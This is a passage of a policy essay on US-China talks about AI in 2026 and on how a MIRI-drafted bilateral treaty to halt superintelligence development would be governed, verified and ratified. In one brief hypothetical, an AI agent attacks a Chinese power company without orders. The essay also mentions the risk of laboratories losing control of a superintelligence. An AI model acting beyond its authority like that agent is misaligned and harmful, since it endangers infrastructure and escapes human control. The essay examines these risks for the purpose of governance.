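Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or the incident channel.

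Trump used the occasion to oppose global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026) and warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). His position had not visibly softened since September.

There is no clear public evidence that the dialogue itself met in November, and neither government has announced a session with participants and a date. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

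### The reported agreement on military AI

In a television interview on November 20, Bessent announced the most substantial result of the Shenzhen meeting. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

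This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent described its scope in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first version but probably not the second. Armed forces already use such guns, so the narrower version is more plausible.

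The evidence for the agreement is also weaker than for the one in Lima, which both governments published. In the Chinese account, Xi's call for human control is about AI in general and does not mention weapons or military operations. China may well accept the principle, since it has said similar things at the UN, but it is hard to hold a government to a private understanding that only the other side has described. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

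In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, and there may not be one. Two countries can agree that a person must approve an attack while each tries to build the better AI system. The agreement was easy to reconcile with competition because it did not restrict AI development, which is discouraging for a superintelligence treaty.

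### What to expect from Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami, where they will probably talk mainly about trade. They have yet to finalize tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

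Rubio expected AI to come up at the G20 too, but Stan reports that the United States, the host, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". A date for the dialogue, a named contact for the incident channel or a Chinese confirmation of the military agreement would each be progress, but a cap on AI development would be very surprising.

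### Is the channel a real first step?

The first argument for the channel is that it would help in an accident, even if both countries kept racing. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company without orders, Beijing might mistake it for an American cyberattack, and a prompt and credible warning could prevent retaliation. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

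Yuyuan Tantian argues that without reports, governments cannot build up a record of cases, so they cannot see how the risks develop or how to control them. Shared testing methods could also help, because two governments that measure dangerous capabilities differently will struggle to agree on when a model has become too dangerous. A bilateral-first treaty such as the MIRI agreement would need some common understanding of this kind, and talks between experts are an easy way to start.

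The analysts ABC News interviewed thought that modest steps could lead to deeper ties, but that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

History gives some reason to doubt the channel. Berkowitz reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Geneva talks also began as a first step, but they ended after one meeting.

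A warning channel can limit the damage from an agent that engineers can shut down. But if the treaty drafters are right about superintelligence, a warning sent after a laboratory has lost control of one could come too late. Their drafts are meant to stop the training run beforehand, and neither the dialogue nor the channel gives either government the power to do that.

The channel is a first step toward managing AI accidents, provided that the two governments define an incident and name the people who will answer. It is a much less convincing step toward a halt, because the two sides have not publicly discussed one and the American government has said that the talks must not become global governance.

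An intermediate goal might be more realistic. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared minimum standard for release would be the first agreement between them to constrain their AI companies directly. But it would apply only to finished models, so companies could still train more powerful ones and use them internally.

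## How would a treaty that starts with the United States and China work?

The MIRI agreement is the most detailed proposal for a treaty that starts with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues start there partly because they expect the two countries to have enough influence to attract nearly every other state. They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, but they wrote the text to be ready if that changed.

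### Who would make the decisions?

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and adopt a budget, which its members would fund. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and decide which research to restrict. The council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years and could recall him or her early.

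The council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a proposal. Each country could also veto any decision of the technical body.

Other countries could join the agreement, but joining would not give them a seat on the council, which MIRI's summary describes as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later add states with particular leverage over AI, and they leave that choice to negotiation. Each new council member would also have a veto, which is a good reason to add few. The council could also invite selected countries to join its debates and see sensitive information without voting.

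The director-general could change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. For example, if researchers discovered how to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the director-general could lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day. If China or the United States objected, the old limit would return after 30 days.

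### How would each country check the other?

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before training began. The inspectors would visit the site and check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either side could refuse or demand changes. This would apply in every member country, so a university in Brazil that wanted to train a model of this size would need both American and Chinese approval. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless a council member vetoed them.

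Each country would also use its intelligence agencies to run its own verification program. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. Scher and colleagues borrowed this approach from American-Soviet nuclear treaties, in which each side checked the other instead of relying on an international agency. The approach suits two governments that distrust each other and would probably distrust a neutral inspector too.

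The treaty is weakest at dealing with secret data centers. A country that suspected one could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The council would have to approve the visit by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Once a visit was approved, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. The council would also rule on violations, apparently by consensus too, and Scher and colleagues do not exclude an accused member from the decision.

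The MIRI agreement models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any party request an inspection anywhere on another party's territory. In 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal, according to a timeline by the Federation of American Scientists. The MIRI agreement effectively restores the right of refusal for the United States and China, the two countries whose secret sites would matter most.

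Perhaps neither country would sign without a veto. Using it would also be informative, because blocking a visit to a suspicious building would confirm some of the rival's fears. But the rival would then have to respond alone, without a finding from the council.

### Changing the agreement and leaving it

Only the council could amend the agreement, and an amendment would take effect as soon as its members agreed. Other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote. A country that joined would accept the existing rules and whatever the United States and China later decided.

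Any party could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause, with 90 days' notice. The MIRI agreement requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to send all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place the council approved, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found.

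A small country might comply with the withdrawal rule. If the United States left, however, it would have to export or destroy most of the world's AI compute while Chinese officials watched, since China would be the only other council member. A government leaving to race toward superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. The United States would also seem to keep its council seat during the notice period, so it could veto any plan for its own chips. The rule might give either power a year's warning that the other was leaving, but it could not guarantee that the chips would be exported or destroyed.

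Scher and colleagues know that exit rules can fail, as UN sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention some stronger options that they left out of the text:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters.
- New chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep running.
- The two powers could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if either power left.

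These would make leaving the treaty much harder, but they would also be dangerous in other disputes. A government with a kill switch could shut down its rival's AI industry during a military crisis unrelated to superintelligence.

### From a joint declaration to a halt

Scher and colleagues do not expect the two governments to adopt all this at once, so they describe a gradual path:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
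2. Senior officials set up secure channels. Every year each government confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they use and where its data centers are. It also gives notice of major training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and test ways of verifying how chips are used. Other countries begin to make commitments too.
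4. The full agreement takes effect.

In two further stages, the world would first use the time to work on alignment and problems such as unemployment, and then develop superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues call the whole path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation" and give no dates. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could create the political will.

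By contrast, *If Anyone Builds It* advises against smaller steps that leave AI research running, arguing in a note to its draft treaty that the situation is already out of hand.

The two governments have completed only small parts of the first two stages, including the incident channel they agreed to in September 2026. They have not promised to disclose data centers or announce training runs. Even if they did, both could keep racing until the third stage, so completing the early stages would be weak evidence that they were willing to stop.

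Delay in the early stages also makes it more likely that someone will train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before that happens, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use the model as well as how developers train its successors.

Joint verification tests may be the most useful part of the path. The two governments could try inspections at a few data centers before either promised to stop anything, and a failed test would at least show them what to fix.

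### How did the book draft differ?

Overlapping authors had put the book draft online two months before the MIRI agreement, with very different institutions.

| | Book draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
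| Other parties | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and the budget | May suggest amendments and attend reviews |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | May go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Amendments | Fail if any party objects | Consensus of the council |
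| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and removal of AI infrastructure | The same |

In the book draft, the United States and China would have two of the 15 votes and no veto over ordinary decisions. Other members could send inspectors to a Chinese data center over China's objection, or lower the training limit even if the United States opposed it. This would largely solve the problem of the secret site. Smaller countries would also have some say in rules that bound them.

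But the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on matters of national security. Washington is hostile to international bodies and China prefers broad consensus, so neither seems likely to choose the book draft over a council in which it could block any decision.

The two-member council could also adapt faster, because only two governments would have to agree to amend the MIRI agreement. Under the book draft, any party could block an amendment, however small its AI industry.

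This would require other countries to give up some confidentiality as well as voting power. The agency in the book draft would generally keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, but the technical body in the MIRI agreement would pass it to the American and Chinese governments. A French company could reasonably worry about showing its training code to officials from the two countries where its main competitors are based.

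### Why would two rivals cooperate?

Enemies have often fought on the same side when both faced a worse enemy, according to MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025). Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia. China's Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Britain allied with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. MIRI argues that governments would set aside their other quarrels if they saw superintelligence as a threat on that scale.

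MIRI does not think both governments would need to be certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. In one scenario it finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident of this, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. The two would then have to stop governments and companies that still hoped to win the race. To put the expense of a halt in perspective, MIRI notes that the Second World War at its peak cost the United States over 40% of its annual economic output, and it expects a halt to cost far less.

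These examples are all coalitions that formed, so they cannot show how often rivals fail to unite. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate an alliance against Germany but could not agree. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead, and joined the war against it only after Germany invaded in 1941. If the treaty drafters are right about superintelligence, governments that waited for a comparable attack would act too late.

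The danger is also harder to identify than a wartime enemy. MIRI acknowledges the possible objection that it is not clear, external or possible to defeat, and replies that it should become clearer with time. But both governments currently regard their own AI laboratories as a source of strength. Unlike a wartime leader facing an invading army, their leaders would have to persuade the public that it would be better to give up a national asset.

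Wartime coalitions also tend to end when the threat does. The Chinese civil war resumed in 1946, and the Americans and Soviets were soon rivals again. MIRI acknowledges this and sees its proposed halt as temporary, but the halt might have to last for decades.

### Have bilateral deals led to wider treaties?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging example. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed separate drafts in 1965. By June 1967 their foreign ministers had agreed on a text "minus the verification clause", according to *Nuclear Treaty*, a 1967 report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. In August the two countries submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee of 18 nations in Geneva. The final text was ready ten months later and the treaty entered into force in March 1970, as Dombey recounts in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

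The two powers did not keep control of the text. They had set up the committee in 1961, but eight of its members were nonaligned, according to the State Department's history of the talks. When they submitted their joint draft, President Lyndon Johnson offered it to all governments to consider and to the committee to negotiate (Johnson, *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, 1967). Brazil, Italy, Nigeria, Romania, Sweden and others proposed amendments. The Americans and Soviets presented revised texts in January and March 1968.

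Countries without nuclear weapons feared that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would leave them "frozen indefinitely into second class status", according to American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. American negotiators therefore wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations too. Hunt's *The Birth of an International Community* credits the final bargain to both Latin American leadership and cooperation between the superpowers.

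But the disarmament clause fell far short of what most non-nuclear states had wanted, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. IDSA's *NPT@50* reports that India had decided to reject the treaty before the two powers presented their joint draft of March 1968.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required much less of its two main drafters. They kept their nuclear weapons and agreed mainly to stop others from getting them. MIRI finds the comparison unsatisfactory because its agreement would stop superpowers, along with everyone else, from developing superintelligence.

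The 1990 chemical weapons accord is a closer precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up weapons of their own. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev promised that their countries would stop production and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002, with on-site inspectors confirming the destruction. Eleven days after the signing, the United States sent the text to the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva (UN, 1990). In January 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it entered into force in 1997.

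The accord never entered into force, but the wider convention did. A bilateral deal can apparently help by showing other countries that the two main powers are serious, even if the deal later lapses.

The process started before the accord. The Federation of American Scientists traces bilateral talks on a joint chemical weapons proposal back to 1974, and by 1984 the Geneva conference was working from an American draft treaty that the Soviet Union had dismissed. In 1983 the Soviets refused to attend a verification workshop at an American site in Utah. In 1987, under a new leader, they showed foreign delegations around one of their chemical weapons sites. Both countries then carried out trial inspections of their chemical industries, much like the tests in MIRI's third stage.

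The case shows how far a government's position can move and how long that can take. The convention entered into force 23 years after the two powers agreed to hold talks. Even a fraction of that time would be too long for a halt that had to begin before the next few generations of models, because Chinese AI companies are probably less than a year behind American ones.

The most recent precedent is the pair of climate targets that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced together in Beijing in November 2014. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Thirteen months later, nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target, as the United States and China had done.

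This was quick partly because it required little of either country. The announcement was not binding, neither country would inspect the other, and each chose a target it thought it could accept. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and left again. A halt on superintelligence would be far more vulnerable to such departures.

In all three cases, an understanding between two rivals helped produce a much wider treaty, but other countries then negotiated the text and received a formal role in it. In August 1967, Soviet negotiators asked for a rule that changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty would need a majority that included the nuclear powers, according to an American *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967). This would have let the nuclear powers block an amendment but not impose one on everyone else. The precedents therefore support starting with two countries more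 than letting those two govern permanently.

### What if the two countries deadlock?

The council would have two members, each with a veto, so it could easily deadlock. The limits would stay in place if it did, which is a fairly good result for an agreement meant to prevent something. Neither country could loosen the ban on large training runs without the other's consent.

A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10^25, above the scale of GPT-4. The agreement's research restrictions are meant to slow this progress, but each country could veto changes to those restrictions too.

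The drafters could reduce the problem by letting a tighter limit stand unless both countries rejected it, while still requiring both to agree to a looser one. Each government would then risk having to accept limits that only its rival wanted, so it would probably insist on some protection against abuse.

Deadlock could also delay permitted work. Because every monitored training run needs approval from both sides, either government could hold up the other's medical or scientific projects during a tariff dispute. The other government could do the same in return, which might discourage the tactic.

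### Why would other countries accept rules made by two?

Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the danger. Outsiders would face chip restrictions and sanctions, and the coalition could also offer its members security and shared AI infrastructure.

This offer is probably attractive to a country with no advanced AI companies, which would give up little and gain access to current systems. Britain, France, Japan or India would have more to lose, because they would have to halt their own ambitions, admit American and Chinese inspectors and accept amendments they couldn't vote on. The complaint about second-class status would be slightly different this time, since the limits on training would be the same for everyone but only the two powers would decide when to change them.

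The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that many such countries would eventually join if they could bargain over the terms. The United States and China could, for example, offer them council seats without a veto. The two countries could keep control over the training limits while letting other members vote on inspections, the budget or the choice of director-general.

### Could the agreement survive a quarrel?

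Relations between the United States and China could worsen over trade, Taiwan or something unforeseen. Scher and colleagues designed the verification rules for governments that do not trust each other, so a dispute would not by itself make inspections pointless. Earlier rivals kept agreements through bad periods. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and it lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations.

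Unlike a missile treaty, which destroys missiles, the MIRI agreement would leave the chips in place. If it collapsed, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in about three hours at full speed. Building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer, but each government would know that the other could restart almost immediately. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, after which a country could need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that this delay was not clearly worth losing the benefits of current AI.

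Funding is another weakness, because only council members would pay for the technical body and they would have to agree on its budget. If the United States and China stopped cooperating, inspectors in every other country could also lose their funding. In the book draft, all parties would contribute and a majority could pass the budget, so inspectors would be more likely to keep working during a dispute between the two powers.

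## What would each of the two powers have to accept?

The same limit on training would require the United States and China to accept different things. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and American companies would account for most of the lost revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. China would have to accept the limit while its models were probably six to nine months behind American ones and its AI compute was about a seventh of the American total.

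Critics in both countries have objected that slowing AI development would put their own side at a disadvantage. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). That week the Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, responded to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Its editorial said the real aim was to "curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei's essay also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China.

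Some friendlier signs have appeared since. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two of them "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Four days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But Trump did not say what the United States would have to accept under the guardrails, and *Qiushi* did not call for slowing AI development.

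### Three ways to divide the burden

Suppose the world's AI compute comes to 100 units. By Epoch AI's customs estimate, 72 are in the United States, 10 are in China and 18 are elsewhere. The table applies three possible rules to those figures. The one-fifth in the last row is only an illustration.

| Rule | American units | Chinese units | Who stops training stronger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap on training | 72 | 10 | Both |
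| Freeze of existing shares | 72 of every 100 | 10 of every 100 | Neither, unless the treaty also caps training |
| Limits mainly on the United States, which leases a fifth of its compute to China | 58 | 24 | The United States first |

Both the MIRI agreement and the book draft set **an equal cap on training**, which China would have to accept while behind the United States. The American lead would not disappear at once, because companies could keep running their existing models. The best of these would still be American, and American data centers could run about seven times as many copies as Chinese ones.

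An equal cap on chips would be much harsher on the United States than on China. If both countries had to stay at China's present level, which neither draft requires, the United States would have to switch off 62 of its 72 units, or 86%.

**A freeze of existing shares** would let both countries add chips, but only in proportion to those shares. If the permitted total grew by 10 units, the United States would get 7.2 and China one.

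China might do better under a freeze, which would protect its share of the world's compute. Without one, that share could easily drop below 10% if export controls hold and Huawei's output falls to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, as Epoch AI thinks possible.

Chinese leaders probably see their shortage of chips as temporary and blame it on American export controls. A freeze would make China's disadvantage permanent and legally binding. American politicians disliked a similar arrangement in 1972, when the SALT I agreement froze missile launchers for five years and left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States had more warheads, yet Congress asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

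Under **limits mainly on the United States**, China could keep training until it reached the American level. Meanwhile, the United States would supply chips, access to models or money in return for China's consent. In one example, leasing a fifth of American compute to China would cut the American compute advantage from about seven to one to a little over two to one.

Chips would be the most valuable inducement the United States could offer China, and the most dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so such a sale would take China from roughly two million H100-equivalents to five million. If China then left the treaty, it would be far better equipped to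 race for superintelligence. Access to American models, or to rented chips in a monitored data center, would be safer because the United States could cut it off, but China would value it less for the same reason.

A one-sided limit on the United States would also need a ceiling for China, because otherwise a Chinese laboratory could build the superintelligence that the treaty was meant to prevent. With that ceiling, the arrangement becomes an equal cap that starts later for China, and American politicians would have to defend helping a rival catch up in the meantime.

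An equal cap on training is the easiest of these rules to defend in both Washington and Beijing, because neither government would have to accept a lower limit than the other. The United States could also offer China access to its existing models as an incentive to join.

### Why might China want inspectors mainly in America?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes a possible future in which monitoring falls mostly on the United States. In early 2026, an American company working with the government builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country steals the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to build something far more capable, and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China check that American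 development is moving slowly. China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of American growth.

This story is one of three offered as plausible, not as a forecast. No such deal happened in early 2026, but the story's division of chips is close to the real one.

A country that is far behind has good reasons to demand one-sided inspection. It probably can't win a race, so its best protection is to know that the leader has stopped. It would also avoid revealing its own weaknesses. Even under identical rules, most of the inspectors would go to the United States, which has 72 of the 82 units in the two countries.

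The American government would have strong objections. China's main leverage in the story is a threat of war, which Washington might not believe. Scher and Thiergart also say that if export controls and very strong security around model weights preserve the American lead, Washington could control frontier AI through its own laws and might not need international cooperation for a time. That alternative looks weak when the lead is so short.

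One-sided monitoring would also leave about two million H100-equivalents in China unwatched, so a treaty against superintelligence would need inspectors in both countries. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make inspection easier by keeping chips in fewer places. But the controls also help convince China that American talk of safety is about containment.

### What would inspection expose?

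Under the MIRI agreement, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Before a monitored training run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. It would also have to hand over copies of the model on request.

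The United States would probably lose more than China from code reviews, because its companies have the most advanced methods and Chinese officials would be among the reviewers. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but they could remember what they saw. American and Chinese officials could also interview AI researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organizations.

China would probably lose more from the register, because smuggled chips may make up about a third of its compute, according to the middle estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Serial numbers could show which chips were smuggled and perhaps who sold them. China would have to admit to having these chips or break the treaty in its first months by hiding them. An amnesty for chips countries already held would remove much of the reason to hide them, though Congress might see it as a reward for smuggling.

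The size of China's largest sites is less of a secret. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. Inspectors could count the chips directly and find out what they were being used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information about who uses it.

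Both countries' armed forces would object to foreigners in their data centers. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, and admit that other parties might find this unfair. They also see an advantage in having a few large, declared data centers, which are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A general in either country could reasonably object that declaring these sites gives an adversary a list of targets.

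### What could inspectors check today?

Inspectors could start immediately with simple methods. They could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Inspectors could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the MIRI agreement would require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

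The less intrusive methods mostly do not exist yet:

- **Chips that report their own location** would need better protection against tampering. Scher and colleagues think robust controls built into chips are two to five years away.
- **A secure processor attached to each AI chip** could check what the chip was doing without revealing the details. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.
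- **Rerunning part of a declared task** would show whether the owner had described it honestly, but it requires a data center that both countries trust with their secrets.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to be more intrusive than one signed in five years, which makes it harder for either government to accept.

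Inspectors would also struggle to find small hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about six megawatts, as much as about 5,500 American homes, and they doubt that power use would reveal such a site. Running at full speed, those chips would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in under three days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings. Most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan.

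### Where would Taiwan fit?

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside AI chips, so no tracking system could work without it. But China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state, while the United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier.

Scher and colleagues propose copying how Taiwan handles nuclear inspections. The government in Taipei signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but it lost China's seat at the UN in 1971 and no longer counts as a party. It says it still considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Under a superintelligence treaty, Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound and admit inspectors without joining.

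The nuclear arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years, and Beijing has tolerated it. American pressure was important to its success, since Washington made Taiwan close a secret nuclear weapons program in 1988.

One important weakness in the comparison is that the IAEA answers to many countries, whereas the technical body in the MIRI agreement would answer only to the United States and China. China claims Taiwan, and the body would pass what it learned to both governments, so TSMC could fear that its manufacturing secrets would end up in Beijing.

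The draft's trade rules would also be a problem for Taiwan. Both powers would have to consent to sales of chip-making equipment between parties, and sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Unless negotiators wrote an exception, China could stop TSMC from buying new machines.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) offers a partial solution. Under it, inspectors waited outside certain factories and checked the large vehicles that came out. Inspectors from third countries could similarly count finished chips at TSMC without learning how the company makes them. Scher and colleagues warn that a chip's purpose is harder to judge from the outside than a missile's, but they think inspectors could recognize current AI chips by features such as their large memory.

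China has some reason to want a workable arrangement. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Taiwan has less reason, because a halt would probably reduce demand for its most valuable product, and with it other countries' interest in defending the island.

### How would each country bind itself?

If all 100 American senators voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, so 34 senators could block it. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988 and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 to 26 in 2010. A superintelligence treaty would have to win votes from both parties, as both of those treaties did.

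A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, which is binding under international law. Presidents make some of these alone and others with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon used the second method for the 1972 missile freeze. A 1961 law required a treaty or legislation for any agreement limiting American armaments, although lawyers could argue about whether a frontier AI model is an armament.

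Congress would probably have to pass a law to make American companies comply with a treaty, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without a similar law, a president would have a weak legal basis for stopping private companies from training models. The Constitution would require the government to compensate private owners if it took over their chips. Limits on publishing AI research would probably face challenges under the First Amendment.

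China's procedure is simpler. The legislature's Standing Committee votes on ratification, but in practice the Communist Party's leaders would already have decided. The committee approved the Paris Agreement on climate change in September 2016, less than five months after China signed it. Chinese officials could also impose the limits on companies quickly. The disadvantage for the United States is that no opposition party or independent court could hold China's leaders to their promise if they changed their minds.

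### Would the United States stay?

The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one, because joining requires the Senate's consent. President Trump gave notice in February 2019 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later without a Senate vote. American courts have been reluctant to interfere. When President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, some members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979.

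President Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without sending it to the Senate, and every change of party in the White House since then has led the United States to leave or rejoin. This is the more worrying precedent for China, because the reversals followed American elections, regardless of what other countries had done.

The nuclear treaties are less clear evidence of American unreliability. The United States said it left the INF Treaty because of Russian violations, although American officials also complained that the treaty did not cover China. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 because its permitted term had ended and the two countries had not negotiated a successor.

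Congress could make it harder for a president to withdraw the United States from a superintelligence treaty by passing a law like the one it passed for NATO in December 2023. That law bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has yet ruled on whether such a restriction is constitutional.

### Would China stay?

China has not left any major arms control treaty it joined. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons. But it has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear arsenal, so it has no record of complying with the kind of limit that a cap on AI would impose.

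When the first Trump administration asked China to join nuclear talks with Russia, China refused because its arsenal was much smaller. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then in charge of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that China would gladly take part the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. The Pentagon estimated that China's warheads numbered in the low 200s that year and more than 600 by mid-2024.

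American skeptics could expect China to treat AI as it treated nuclear weapons, refusing limits while it is behind and using the time to catch up. Chinese officials could reply that a limit on the weaker country would only have locked in its weakness. The nuclear record suggests that China would reject a freeze of existing shares. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to an equal cap on training, which would restrict the leader at least as much.

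China has also used arms control talks to protest about other matters. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Talks can stop for months without much immediate harm, but if China suspended inspections for as long after another arms sale, a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s could complete dozens of banned training runs.

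## Could one power hold back first and bring the other along?

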